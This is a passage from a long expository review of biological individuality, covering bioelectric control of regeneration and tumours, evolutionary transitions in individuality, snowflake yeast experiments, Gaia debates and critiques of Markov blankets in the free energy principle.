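Planarians are flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a fragment. In *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients*, Durant, Morokuma and colleagues (2017) cut the heads and tails off genetically identical worms. They kept the trunks for up to three days in octanol, which blocks gap junctions, then moved them to plain water. Three weeks after the cut, 25% of nearly 600 trunks had grown a head at each end, 72% looked normal, and the rest had no eyes.

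Octanol leaves the worms' tissue within a day, but its effect lasted. When Durant and colleagues recut 100 two-headed worms in plain water, all of them regrew two heads. They also recut 155 treated worms that looked normal, and 23% of these grew two heads, which untreated fragments of this size never do.

Before the second cut, the normal-looking worms had normal tissues, a normal distribution of dividing cells and normal activity in the genes that Durant and colleagues checked. But a voltage-sensitive dye showed that in the worms that later grew two heads, cells near the tail were depolarised (less negative inside), as cells near the head usually are. Durant and colleagues then recut two-headed worms and treated them with a drug that makes cells more negative. Of the 102 treated worms, 34% grew a single head, and they continued to do so through at least four more rounds of cutting. All 102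 control worms grew two heads.

The lasting reset is good evidence that voltage helps to control the outcome. The dye measurements are weaker evidence because they cover only the outermost 0.05 millimetres of the worm and focus on worms that went on to grow two heads. The worms that stayed normal may have had the same voltage pattern. *Physiological controls of large-scale patterning in planarian regeneration* also reports that the drug can leave even ordinary worms with no head. The loss of one head is therefore unsurprising, but we still need to explain why the change lasted.

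One can describe all this without mentioning goals. Briefly blocking the gap junctions moves the tissue into another long-lasting state, which changes the chance that a head will form at a rear wound, and a drug can move the tissue back. Levin calls the shape that a worm would rebuild after injury its "target morphology". The term fits the two-headed worms, which rebuild two heads every time, better than the normal-looking ones, because two pieces of the same normal-looking worm can grow different numbers of heads. If a quarter of the one-headed worms become two-headed at each cut, fewer than a third will still have one head after four cuts.

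### Voltage and tumours in tadpoles

Cancer cells tend to be depolarised. *Bioelectric Dysregulation in Cancer Initiation, Promotion, and Progression* gives a voltage of −60 millivolts for normal human breast cells and −13 millivolts for breast cancer cells from patients. Chernet and Levin (2014), in *Transmembrane voltage potential of somatic cells controls oncogene-mediated tumorigenesis at long-range*, tested whether making cells more negative could prevent tumours. They injected one cell of each frog embryo, at the 16-cell stage, with RNA for a cancer-causing protein. Up to half of embryos treated this way develop tumour-like growths, in which disorganised cells divide too often. They also injected a distant cell in the same embryo with RNA for a potassium channel, which makes the cells that carry it more negative.

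The channel reduced the number of embryos with growths by 29% for one cancer-causing gene and about 35% for another, even though the cancer-causing protein was still present. For a third gene, KRAS, the experimenters raised embryos in water with extra chloride, which also makes cells more negative, and the number with growths fell by 37.5%. Adding more of a chloride channel far from the KRAS cells brought the reduction to 44%. *Use of genetically encoded, light-gated ion translocators to control tumorigenesis* (Chernet, Adams and colleagues, 2016) also reports fewer KRAS growths after channels and pumps were switched on with light. The 2014 experiments used hundreds of embryos per treatment, so the effect is probably real, but more than half of the embryos expected to develop growths still did.

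The explanation is probably chemical. Chernet and Levin traced the effect to butyrate, a small molecule that bacteria living in the tadpole seem to supply. A cell's voltage affects how much butyrate crosses its membrane, and butyrate inhibits an enzyme that helps control which genes are active. The experiments show that distant cells influence whether a tumour forms, but not that the treatment restored a goal to the cells.

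### Cancer as a smaller self

Levin describes cancer as a shrinking of the self. A healthy cell works to maintain the whole body. If its gap junctions close, it treats the rest of the body as its environment and returns to the goals of a single-celled organism, which are to multiply and to move wherever conditions are best. Levin stresses that the cell is no more selfish than before, because it still works only for its self, which has shrunk to one cell. He thinks the time span of its goals shrinks too, from maintaining the body for decades to growing rapidly, which may kill both the host and the tumour within a year.

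The ordinary account explains cancer by mutation and selection, without referring to goals. Cells acquire mutations as they divide. A cell with a mutation that makes it divide faster or survive longer leaves more descendants, which inherit the mutation. A line of cells that collects several such mutations can become a tumour. This also explains why a tumour kills its host. The cells that multiply fastest become more common, even if their growth later kills the body.

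Some of Levin's evidence is hard to explain by mutation and selection alone. Depolarising one group of cells in a genetically normal tadpole makes its pigment cells, including distant ones, multiply and invade other tissues. In any one tadpole, either all the pigment cells change or none do, and separate mutations would not change them all at once. But a signal that reached every pigment cell could produce this result, and Chernet and Levin report that the effect depends on serotonin.

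Other evidence from Levin's laboratory counts against the simple version of his account. If cancer begins when cells lose contact with the body, closing gap junctions should produce more tumours. *Long-range gap junctional signaling controls oncogene-mediated tumorigenesis in Xenopus laevis embryos* (Chernet, Fields and Levin, 2015) reports the opposite in tadpoles with the KRAS oncogene. A dye that passes through gap junctions spread from the tumour cells into healthy tissue in all five animals tested, so the tumours were not isolated. Blocking gap junctions lowered the incidence of tumours by 6.6% when done on the tumour's side of the body and by 15.8% when done on the opposite side. Adding permanently open junctions throughout the body or away from the tumour raised the incidence by 6.4% to 11.4%.

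The same paper cites evidence on the other side, including a 25-fold increase in liver tumours among mice that lack one gap junction protein. Contact between cells can evidently suppress or promote tumours, depending on which signals pass and where. *Cancer: A bioelectric disease?* treats voltage as a consequence of cancer-causing mutations and, in some settings, also as a cause of malignant behaviour.

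Both accounts can be partly right. A mutation might disconnect a cell from its neighbours, and selection would then explain why its descendants spread. The accounts differ more over treatment. Levin hopes doctors could reconnect cancer cells to the body instead of killing them. If selection is at work, any cells that fail to respond should multiply and bring the tumour back. Following reconnected tumours for long enough would test this.

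Levin's account also oversimplifies the shrinking. He notes that some tumours, called teratomas, contain well-formed teeth and hair, so their cells are still cooperating on something larger than a cell. Some biologists regard a tumour as an organ that recruits healthy cells.

### Measuring a goal

Researchers have not agreed on how to calculate the size of a cognitive light cone, and Levin calls his own measure only semi-quantitative. Besides space and time, Pezzulo and Levin include dimensions such as the complexity of the goals and the variety of means for reaching them, and they say that the dimensions need not increase together. A honeybee, for example, navigates over long distances but has a short time horizon. Without a rule for weighing one dimension against another, the question of which of two systems has the larger cone often has no answer.

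How far a goal reaches in time is especially unclear. A thermostat can hold a room at 20°C for fifty years without having a fifty-year goal, because it only compares the present temperature with the set point. The harvester ant colony regulates its foraging for decades, but each ant responds to recent encounters. Tissues that maintain a body for a century may likewise only be correcting present errors. If so, their goals never extended far into the future, and cancer would not shorten that reach.

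The goals may also be nothing more than an observer's description. One could say that a marble in a bowl seeks the bottom, since it returns there whenever someone pushes it, but the laws of motion already predict everything it does. Levin accepts that a goal is a way of describing a system. In his view, the right level of description is the one that gives "prediction and control with the least effort". By that standard, physics is the better way to describe a marble and goals are the better way to describe a person, but only experiments can show which is better for a tissue.

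This is sensible as a working rule. Levin's example is a 24-hour drug treatment that sets off eleven months of limb regrowth, with no need to direct individual cells. But a long response to a brief trigger doesn't establish that a system has a goal, since a push can also set off a long row of dominoes. A better test is to interfere halfway and see whether the system still reaches the same result. Tadpoles pass this test. When experimenters disturb the positions of the eyes and jaws, these organs move along unusual paths and stop once the face is roughly normal. The flatworm experiments support the rule less directly, because the idea for the drug that reset the worms came from a map of voltages and would have made sense without reference to goals.

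A drawback of Levin's rule is that it makes the boundary of a self depend on what people can currently predict and control. If biologists learned to predict a limb's regrowth easily from its molecules, the limb would no longer count as a self, although nothing in it had changed. Levin seems willing to accept this, since he expects more than one useful definition of an agent.

### Freedom at the lower levels

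Pezzulo and Levin attribute the growth of cognitive light cones to five features of living things. Organisms set their own goals, assemble themselves from parts that are also active, rebuild themselves continually, use physical constraints and send signals throughout the body. In one example, barium in the water destroys a flatworm's head, and the worm grows a new one that tolerates barium after changing the activity of only a handful of genes. Pezzulo and Levin do not regard growth as inevitable, since cones can also shrink, fragment or conflict. They support their account with examples, but do not test which of the five features matter most.

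Several of these features require the parts of a system to have some freedom. In *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett proves a theorem about how much freedom they need. He treats a system as a stack of layers, such as cells, organs and the whole organism. Each layer has a policy that commits it to some things and leaves others open. Bennett defines a policy's weakness as the number of ways to add commitments to it without contradiction, including adding none, so a weak policy is a flexible one. The options a layer's policy leaves open become the basic terms in which the next layer up can act.

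Write W for the weakness of the lower policy and C for the number of correct outputs in the upper layer's task. Let U be the upper layer's utility, meaning the largest number of options that a correct policy there can leave open beyond those C outputs. Then

U + C ≤ 2^W

The proof is by counting. W options in the lower layer supply at most W terms to the upper layer. Each statement in the upper layer either includes or omits each term, so there are at most 2^W statements, and every option open to the upper layer is one of these statements. If the cells' policy has a weakness of 3, the organ has at most eight statements, and its utility for a task with five correct outputs is at most 3. If a tighter policy reduces the cells' weakness to 2, the organ has at most four statements, so it cannot have a task with five correct outputs.

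The theorem sets an upper limit on adaptability but does not guarantee a minimum, so flexible cells can still form an organ that adapts badly. The limit also rises very quickly with weakness. A weakness of 20 already allows more than a million statements, so the limit will matter mainly where the lower layer has very little freedom.

Bennett uses the same framework to describe how a collective breaks up. Suppose one cell can survive under policies A or B, a second under B or C, and a third under B or D. All three can follow B, so they can act as one. If a new constraint rules out B for the third cell, the first two can still follow B together, but the third can survive only by leaving and following D. Bennett calls this cancer-like "purely by analogy". The third cell leaves because it can no longer follow the policy the others share. Levin instead proposes that a cancer cell leaves because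 it has lost contact with the other cells.

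## The evolutionary view: groups become individuals when selection acts on the whole

A cell that multiplies at its neighbours' expense may leave more descendants than one that cooperates. Natural selection would then seem to work against bodies and colonies, where most members leave few descendants or none. Palacios and colleagues assumed that selection had produced cells ready to join a larger whole, but did not explain how. Evolutionary biologists answer that selection also acts on groups, and that a group becomes an individual when selection on the group as a whole outweighs selection among its parts.

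Biologists call this change a major transition, or an evolutionary transition in individuality. *Cancer and intercellular cooperation* defines it as the parts losing their ability to replicate independently. Genes joined to form genomes, simple cells combined into cells with a nucleus, cells formed bodies, and insects formed colonies. The products of one transition became the parts in a later one, which would explain why living things are nested.

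Some transitions joined unrelated partners. Cells with a nucleus, for example, arose when one cell engulfed another. But bodies and insect colonies began as groups of relatives, as Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, explains. Relatedness matters because a gene can spread by helping copies of itself in other individuals. According to Hamilton's rule, a gene for helping to raise siblings spreads if

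b × r(siblings) > c × r(offspring)

Here b is the number of extra siblings the helper raises, c is the number of its own offspring it gives up, and r is its relatedness to each. In a body grown from one cell, both values of r are 1. In a colony whose queen mated with one male, both are 0.5. In either case they cancel out, so helping spreads if b is greater than c. If the queen mated with many males, a helper's relatedness to its siblings would approach 0.25, and it would have to raise about two siblings for each offspring it gave up. *Multicellularity in animals* reports that colonies with sterile workers evolved only where queens mated with a single male for life.

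### Two groups of ten

Selection can favour cooperators overall even when they have fewer offspring than the non-cooperators in every group. Suppose there are two groups of ten, with eight cooperators in one and two in the other. Each member has 1 offspring plus 3 times the share of cooperators in its group, but a cooperator has 0.5 fewer because of the effort of helping.

| | First group | Second group | Both together |
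|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators at the start | 8 of 10 (80%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Offspring per cooperator | 2.9 | 1.1 | 2.54 |
| Offspring per non-cooperator | 3.4 | 1.6 | 1.96 |
| Cooperators among the offspring | 23.2 of 30 (77%) | 2.2 of 15 (15%) | 25.4 of 45 (56%) |

The cooperators' share falls within each group but rises in the population as a whole, because the group with more cooperators produces twice as many offspring. Biologists call this multilevel selection, since selection acts against cooperation within each group and in favour of it between groups.

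The gain does not last if the groups stay apart. Under the same rule, the cooperators' overall share peaks at about 65% after three generations, drops below 50% by the eighth and then falls towards zero, because non-cooperators keep gaining within the larger group. Doolittle (2025), in *Darwinizing Gaia*, quotes the philosopher Samir Okasha as saying that this kind of selection requires groups to "reappear" regularly, although they need not be the offspring of earlier groups.

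In this example, re-forming the groups at random would not be enough for cooperators to gain. Each cooperator adds 0.3 offspring to every member of its group, including itself, but loses 0.5 of its own. In random groups, cooperators and non-cooperators receive the same help from others on average, so cooperators have 0.2 fewer offspring. They gain only if individuals tend to be grouped with others of their own kind. In the extreme case, one individual founds each group and all its members are of the same kind. Cooperators then have 3.5 offspring each and non-cooperators have 1.

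### Bottlenecks, germ lines and policing

Most animals start as a single fertilised egg, so their cells begin genetically identical. Biologists call this stage a single-cell bottleneck. Mutations still arise as the body grows, and a mutant cell may outgrow its neighbours. But if a mutation gets into an egg or sperm, every cell of the resulting body carries it, and the whole body bears the consequences.

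Early in development, many animals also set aside a germ line, the cells that will produce eggs or sperm. A skin cell that divides too fast can kill the animal, but it cannot leave descendants in the next generation because it is not part of the germ line.

In many species of ants, bees and wasps, workers can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. Workers in some species prevent one another from reproducing, which biologists call policing. Bourke argues that policing helped keep colonies stable, and so allowed some of them to evolve larger differences between queens and workers.

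The comparative evidence is stronger for germ lines than for bottlenecks. *Conflict-reducing innovations in development enable increased multicellular complexity* compares organisms from several separate origins of multicellularity. Those with an early germ line had more cell types, but not more cells, than those with a late germ line or none. Organisms that always pass through a single-cell bottleneck had no more cells or cell types than those that reproduce by splitting. This comparison cannot show that germ lines caused the extra cell types. Organisms with a strict bottleneck also tend to have an early germ line, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

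Biologists also disagree about how much conflict had to be suppressed when bodies and colonies first arose. Jacobus Boomsma argues that there was none, since a helper was as closely related to its siblings as to its own offspring. Bourke agrees about bodies, whose first cells were identical, but not about colonies. Even if relatedness was equal at the start, conflict could arise if a daughter mated with an outsider and replaced the founding queen. Her sisters would then be raising nieces and nephews, who are less closely related to them than siblings are.

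### A thousand days of snowflake yeast

The longest-running experiment on the evolution of multicellularity uses baker's yeast, which normally lives as single cells. Deleting a gene called ACE2 makes the cells stay attached after dividing and form branching clusters known as snowflakes. A cluster reproduces when crowding breaks off a branch. *Proteostatic tuning underpins the evolution of novel multicellular traits* describes how the yeast grows for 24 hours in 10 millilitres of nutrient broth before each round of selection, in which the experimenters keep the clusters that sink fastest. Larger clusters sink faster, so this selects whole clusters for their size.

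Tong, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Genome duplication in a long-term multicellularity evolution experiment*, followed ten populations, half of them able to use oxygen, for 1,000 days (about 5,000 generations). Within 600 days, the clusters that could not use oxygen became about 20,000 times larger, enough to be visible to the naked eye. Those that could use it grew only about sixfold, because oxygen does not spread far into a cluster. *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles* attributes the large size to looser packing, stronger bonds between cells, and entangled branches that hold a cluster together even if one bond breaks.

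All ten populations also doubled their genomes, from two sets of chromosomes to four, and the doubled cells were dominant by day 50. To find out why, Tong and colleagues engineered yeast with four sets and mixed it with yeast that had two. The share of yeast with four sets rose from 53% to 82% in three days of selection for sinking. The team also grew 40 populations of the day-1,000 yeast on a solid surface, which favours small clusters. After 70 days, 22 had lost DNA, and nine of these were back to roughly the original amount. This is strong evidence that selection on clusters had preserved the doubled genome, an unstable change, for thousands of generations.

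*Metabolically driven flows enable exponential growth in macroscopic multicellular yeast* (2025) reports that the metabolism of large yeast clusters sets the surrounding liquid in motion. The flow carries nutrients to inner cells that might otherwise starve, so the clusters can keep growing exponentially.

Snowflake yeast has a bottleneck as a side effect of its branching shape. *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast* explains that this shape makes each new cluster pass through a single-cell stage, so the cells in a cluster usually belong to one clone. However, the bottleneck does not keep outsiders away. *Population density constrains coexistence of cooperative and cheating Kluyveromyces lactis* describes a single-celled strain of another yeast that grows faster than the snowflakes and attaches to them, so it sinks when they do.

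The yeast has not completed a transition. Its clusters have no separate germ line, and the largest kinds occasionally produce strains that no longer form large clusters. Libby and Ratcliff, in *Ratcheting the evolution of multicellularity*, describe a process in which cells acquire traits that increasingly tie them to group life. The yeast loses its gains easily, which suggests that this process has not gone far.

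The experimenters also made large size an advantage by selecting for sinking, which, according to *Oxygen suppression of macroscopic multicellularity*, is not meant to copy any particular natural cause. In nature, early groups may not have needed a direct advantage over single cells. The Max Planck Society's *Multicellularity may have evolved without direct benefits* (2026) describes a mathematical model in which groups can evolve because they escape competition or make better use of rich habitats.

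### Individuals as summaries

Experimenters who study these transitions often measure groups because measuring every cell would take too long. Bourrat (2023), in *A coarse-graining account of individuality*, builds a theory on this practice. He regards a higher-level individual as a summary of what its parts are doing, with some detail left out. Unlike Krakauer and colleagues, he considers the effort a prediction takes as well as its accuracy.

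His test compares two predictions. The first is made by following every part forward in time and then summarising the result, and the second by summarising the parts at the start and predicting from that summary alone. If the two nearly agree, it is reasonable to treat the group as an individual.

In Bourrat's example, three neighbouring cells head in directions of 240°, 220° and 200°. A single larger entity heading at 220° summarises them well, because no cell's direction differs from it by more than 20°. If the directions are 350°, 240° and 80°, he gives the average as about 223°, which is wrong by up to 143°. Averaging them as compass directions gives about 355°, which is still wrong by up to 115°, so neither average is a good summary. A group should pass the test for many traits and in different environments, because unconnected cells may all head the same way when there is food nearby.

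The same test works on the two groups of ten. The group with eight cooperators triples in the first generation. If we treat the group as one thing that always triples, we predict 270 members after three generations, but tracking its members separately gives about 252. By the eighth generation the prediction is more than double the actual size, because the share of cooperators has fallen. A group made up only of cooperators grows 3.5-fold every generation, so a single growth rate predicts its size exactly. A bottleneck therefore makes a group easier to summarise as well as less prone to conflict.

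Bourrat uses this account to reinterpret evolutionary transitions. Biologists can measure a group's success by how many members it produces or by how many new groups it produces. These measures can rank groups differently. One group might produce eight cells that form two groups, while another might produce six cells that form three. On an influential view that Okasha helped develop, a transition is complete when the success of groups no longer depends on the success of their members. Bourrat objects that this independence appears only when researchers measure group success and member success in different environments. In the same environment, at equilibrium, the two rise and fall together.

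He concludes that selection does not move to a new level during a transition. Instead, following every part comes to require too many calculations. A researcher limited to 100 calculations, for example, could follow ten cells for ten steps or two groups for 50.

On this view, individuals are less than fully real, a status Bourrat calls "quasi-ontological". A complete description of the parts would leave nothing out, but nobody has one, so biologists have to treat the group as if it were an individual. This removes the mystery of how a new level appears, but, as with Levin's rule, an animal could stop counting as an individual once computers were fast enough to describe all its parts. A more defensible position is that researchers choose how much detail to leave out, but whether they can do so safely depends on facts about the organism, such as whether its body starts from one cell.

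### Selection without reproduction

Ecosystems and the biosphere last a long time without clearly reproducing. In the 1970s, James Lovelock and Lynn Margulis proposed the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that life regulates conditions on Earth for its own benefit. Most evolutionary biologists rejected it because there is only one biosphere and it has no offspring.

Ecosystems have a related problem, which Doolittle describes using the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's phrase "too many parents". A new ecosystem recruits organisms from many older ones, so it does not resemble any of them in particular. The same is true of many animals considered together with their microbes. This is a reason to exclude most of a person's microbes from the evolutionary individual, even if the person depends on them.

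Doolittle argues that differences in survival can be enough for selection, even without reproduction. Suppose 1,000 systems never reproduce. Half have a 90% chance of surviving each century and half have an 80% chance. After ten centuries, about 174 of the more durable systems and 54 of the others remain, so the more durable systems' share has risen from 50% to 76%. Doolittle's own example is the clade, which consists of an ancestor and all its descendants. A clade cannot reproduce, but some clades outlast others, perhaps because their species are more varied. He thinks the clade containing all present life outlasted rival clades.

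This kind of selection is limited because the population only shrinks. *Overlapping attempts to falsify and Darwinize the Gaia hypothesis* points out that, without reproduction and mutation to supply new variants, selection may only sort the variety that was there at the start.

Hermida and Okasha (2025), in *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere*, accept that persistence alone can be selected for in a population, but object to extending the idea to a single biosphere. If there were only one system and we did not know whether it was the durable kind, its surviving ten centuries would still raise the probability that it was from 50% to 76%. But this would change only our estimate, since there would be no other system for it to outlast.

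A class of schoolchildren may all be good at music because the school trained each child, or because it admitted only children who passed a music exam. Natural selection works like the exam, so it needs a range of candidates. Early rivals to present life would not provide that range, because they must have died out long before the appearance of most of the traits that the Gaia hypothesis tries to explain.

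Lenton (2025), in *The evolution of Gaia(s)*, agrees that a single biosphere cannot evolve by natural selection at its own level, and looks for selection among its parts, such as ecosystems and nutrient cycles, which differ in how well they persist and spread. He also draws on Ashby's idea that a system keeps changing until it finds a stable state. Some species usually survive each upheaval, and a more diverse set of survivors has more ways to form a stable arrangement. If each upheaval erased everything, later states would be no more stable than earlier ones. In the Tangled Nature model, which Rajpal and colleagues also used, ecosystems tend to become larger and more diverse, and upheavals become rarer. Lenton does not mind whether biologists call the selection among parts "natural selection".

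Hermida and Okasha allow that later states of the biosphere may be more resilient, but they would not call this an adaptation of the biosphere. They also point out that, with only one biosphere to study, nobody can tell whether it lasted because of its stabilising cycles or because of luck. Using a different term for its resilience does not solve this problem. Lenton's account does predict how biospheres in general develop, and finding life on other planets would make it possible to test those predictions.

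## Do persisting systems have the statistical boundary the theory requires?

The free energy view requires systems to have Markov blankets, whereas natural selection can act on an ant colony without one and a cell can produce itself without one. Friston argued in 2013 that blankets are almost inevitable wherever forces act only over short distances. He reasoned that because the inside and outside of a system do not act on each other directly, they are conditionally independent at steady state given the boundary. Critics have shown that this does not follow. Defenders now accept this, but the two sides disagree about how often the inference fails and how much the failures matter.

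The step is valid in Pearl's graphs because influence runs from causes to effects and never loops back. But a persisting system keeps changing, and its parts affect one another repeatedly. Its boundary's earlier states cannot be recovered from the current one, even though they affected both sides.

### What a snapshot leaves out

Three variables are enough to show the problem. Let the exterior e drive the boundary b, and let b drive the interior m, with no influence in the other direction. In each short time dt, e moves by −e dt, b by (e − b)dt and m by (b − m)dt, and each receives an independent random kick of variance 2dt. This obeys the table of influences in the free energy argument, with b as a sensory state and no active states. At steady state the covariance matrix, with the variables in the order m, b, e, has these rows:

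(15/8, 7/8, 1/4)
(7/8, 3/2, 1/2)
(1/4, 1/2, 1)

Once b is known, the remaining covariance between m and e is

1/4 − (7/8 × 1/2)/(3/2) = 1/4 − 7/24 = −1/24

So b is not a Markov blanket, even though e can affect m only through b. If b is 0 and e is 3, the best guess for m is −0.15, because m lags behind b. When e is high and b is only 0, b was probably lower a moment ago, and m still reflects those lower values.

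The remainder is larger when the boundary drives both sides. Suppose b moves by −b dt, while e moves by (b − e)dt and m by (b − m)dt. This also fits the table, with b as an active state. The covariance of m and e given b is now +1/4, because both depend on b's past values. The harvester colony might behave the same way. Departing foragers reduce both the seeds near the nest and the number of ants waiting inside. Someone who knows the current rate of departure and finds few seeds left can infer that many ants went out earlier and that fewer are therefore waiting now.

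In the two-way Gaussian example from the first section, the covariance of m and e given b is exactly 0. b is both a common cause and a common effect of m and e. As a common cause, it makes them rise and fall together even when its present value is known. As a common effect, it makes them vary in opposite directions once its value is known, because if e has been pushing b up to a given level, m has probably been pushing it up less. With equal influences and equal noise, these two tendencies cancel exactly. This particular cancellation cannot happen under the table of influences, where the inside and the outside cannot both push on the same boundary variable. A system that follows the table can still have an exact blanket if its four groups form a chain, external–sensory–active–internal, with equal influence in both directions along each link.

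Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) gave counterexamples with all four groups in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*. In one of them, each group is a single variable that decays at rate 1, and every influence the table allows has a strength of −2/3. The inside and the outside still have a correlation of about 0.15 given the sensory and active states. When Biehl and his co-authors varied one of the coupling strengths, the dependence vanished only at a few isolated values. They also found a system in which the inside and the outside act on each other directly but are conditionally independent, so the absence of direct influence neither implies conditional independence nor follows from it.

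### Circulating flow

Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, replied that some of these observations were correct but that none undermined the principle. They conceded that sparse coupling does not always produce a blanket, and wrote that the principle applies only where it does. They admitted that early versions of the theory had not made this explicit, and looked for an extra condition under which sparse coupling would be enough to produce a blanket.

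The condition concerns Q, the part of the motion that circulates among states of equal probability. At equilibrium Q is zero, and the system's regular motion follows the slope of the surprise. If e does not affect the motion of m, the surprise then has no term that multiplies m by e, so the two are conditionally independent. This reasoning fails when Q is not zero, because m and e may be statistically linked while other effects cancel the influence of that link on the motion of m.

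Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, worked out exactly when this happens in systems with a Gaussian steady state. Write H for the precision matrix, in which the entry for m and e is zero if and only if they are conditionally independent given everything else. In the linear case, if e has no direct influence on m, that entry is zero if and only if

Σᵢ Qₘᵢ Hᵢₑ = 0

where the sum runs over every variable i except m. Each term multiplies the circulating flow between m and some variable i by the statistical link between i and e. In the one-way example there are two terms. The one for e itself is 1/4 × 131/109, or about 0.300, and the one for b is 5/8 × (−46/109), or about −0.264. They nearly cancel, but they leave 0.037. The first term also shows how circulation spreads, since m and e have a circulating flow of 1/4 between them although neither acts on the other.

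Friston, Da Costa and Parr require that no flow circulate between the internal and active states on one side and the sensory and external states on the other. In a linear system, this condition and the table of influences together guarantee an exact blanket. Flow may still circulate between internal and active states, as in the rhythms that drive breathing, and between external and sensory states, as when an eardrum vibrates with the air. This improves on a stricter version, which also excluded those two kinds of circulation. Biehl and colleagues had shown that under the stricter version, sensory states could not directly influence internal states, nor active states external ones, so it was hard to see why they should be called sensory and active.

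The improved condition still restricts how a system can interact with its surroundings. With one sensory state, one active state and equal noise, it requires the two states to influence each other equally strongly. In the colony, the rate at which foragers leave would have to affect the rate at which they return exactly as much as the return rate affects the departure rate. Nothing in the biology of foraging suggests such a balance. The reply therefore keeps the mathematics valid by assuming a blanket, and abandons the 2013 claim that short-range forces are enough to produce one.

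### Exact blankets are rare

In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) asked how many systems meet the theory's conditions. They studied linear systems whose variables influence one another only weakly. The blanket holds if one counts only the largest effects of the coupling. At the next level of accuracy, a dependence between the inside and the outside appears whenever the same sensory or active state influences both. If both influences have a strength of 0.2 and the noise is as in the examples above, the corresponding entry in the precision matrix is about −0.01 instead of 0. The entry stays at zero at this level if influence runs in a single circle, from outside to senses to inside to actions and back, but stronger coupling generally breaks the blanket there too. Aguilera and colleagues concluded that the conditions hold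 only in "a very narrow space of parameters", which excludes the asymmetric exchanges with the environment expected of living things.

Exact blankets are rare, but approximate ones can still be useful. When coupling strengths can take any value, a quantity that depends on them will seldom be exactly zero, so it is more useful to ask how far from zero it is. In the one-way example, halving both couplings shrinks the covariance from −1/24 to −1/288, and doubling them raises it to −1/3. Even at the original strength, knowing b reduces the information that m and e share from about 0.017 nats to 0.0008, so b would do as a blanket for many purposes.

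Heins joined two of the critics to study nonlinear systems. In *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium*, Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues (2022) examined two chaotic Lorenz systems, each with three variables, linked through one variable in each. Friston and his co-authors had earlier found a blanket in such a pair by approximating its steady state with a bell-shaped distribution. The team instead estimated the probabilities from ten million simulated trajectories, and found that the two systems' other variables were still dependent on each other given the two linking variables. With the coupling switched off, the estimated dependence was close to zero, as expected.

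Their other model, a version of the Ising model of magnetism, gives firmer evidence because they could calculate its probabilities exactly. It has six units that are each either up or down, connected so that the inside and the outside never interact directly. When the two units in each connected pair influence each other equally, the model settles into equilibrium and has an exact blanket. The team then gave the connections random, unequal strengths in 10,000 different ways. Systems further from equilibrium tended to have a stronger dependence between inside and outside, given the boundary's state. This is a difficulty for a theory of living things, which are all far from equilibrium. But both models have only six variables, and the team left open whether larger systems would behave differently.

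Another objection in the 2021 paper applies even where an exact blanket exists. The free energy argument describes the average motion of the external states given the boundary, which can differ from the motion of the most likely external state. In the two-way Gaussian example, the most likely value of e is b/2, so it changes whenever b does. But the regular motion of e, averaged over its likely values, is b − 2(b/2) = 0 for every b. Someone who used this average to predict the most likely value of e would wrongly conclude that it never changes.

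Ramstead and colleagues reply that in such systems the most likely exterior has no motion of its own for the interior to track, apart from random fluctuations. They say the principle still applies to these systems but reveals nothing interesting about them. The reply is consistent but leaves a gap, because an exact blanket is easiest to prove in linear systems and hardest to check in the systems about which the principle is supposed to be informative.

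### Approximate blankets in large systems

The main defence is that living systems are large, and that approximate blankets become common as systems grow. *Weak Markov Blankets in High-Dimensional, Sparsely-Coupled Random Dynamical Systems* (Sakthivadivel, 2022) defines a weak blanket as one that has to separate only the internal and external variables on which the system's existence depends, over the timescale that matters. Perfect separation would be the wrong requirement for a cell, because it constantly exchanges molecules with its surroundings.

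Sakthivadivel's measure of how far a system is from having a blanket uses the sum in Heins and Da Costa's condition. Let X be that sum for one internal and one external variable, divided by the largest value it could have. In a system of n variables, for any threshold ε,

P(|X| > ε) < 2 exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

With ε = 0.1, the bound is above 1 for a system of 101 variables, so it places no limit on the probability. For 1,001 variables the probability is below 0.014, and for 10,001 it is below 10⁻²¹. The proof assumes that the terms of the sum vary independently from system to system and average zero, though a weaker version allows some dependence among them.

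X is in effect an average over n − 1 terms, but conditional independence depends on their total. X can therefore be small even when the total is large. With 1,001 variables and terms no larger than 1, a total of 90 gives an X of only 0.09. If the terms kept the same typical size as the system grew, their total would tend to grow too, roughly as the square root of n. Sakthivadivel acknowledges that the proof concerns how good a blanket is relative to the size of the system. Getting a blanket that is good in absolute terms also requires assuming that nearly all the terms are zero, because most internal variables have no appreciable link with most external ones.

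That assumption is plausible for things spread out in space, and Heins and Da Costa rely on a similar one. They acknowledge that whether it is fair depends on what one already believes about real systems. Short-range influence does not quite guarantee it. In a longer chain built from the one-way example, the first variable has a circulating flow with every later one, but the strength of that flow halves with each step (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on). Distant parts are therefore nearly but not exactly separate, and a thicker boundary should work better than a thin one. With two boundary variables between e and m, the covariance given both is about −0.014, a third of what it was with one.

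Ramstead and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that the probability of finding a blanket tends to one as systems grow, and that most physical systems are large enough, since even a teaspoon of water contains about 10²³ molecules. But the theorem does not show that a boundary chosen in advance, such as a cell's membrane, will statistically separate its inside from its outside. It also gives no reason to expect better blankets around living things than around arbitrary regions of the water.

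In *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, Sakthivadivel (2022) grants that the critics' derivations are largely correct and offers another defence, based on paths instead of states. This works for the one-way example, where the −1/24 arises only because the present value of b leaves out its past. But like every path version, it has a weaker connection with persistence.

### Chemical spots that divide

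In October 2026 John Pearson of Los Alamos tested the blanket condition on a system that looks more like an organism, in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray--Scott Spots?* The Gray–Scott model simulates two chemicals spreading across a surface. The substrate is constantly replenished, and the activator uses it to make more of itself and then decays. Under suitable conditions the activator forms round spots that grow, divide, compete for substrate and die. All the interactions are local, so if short-range forces produce blankets, the spots should have them.

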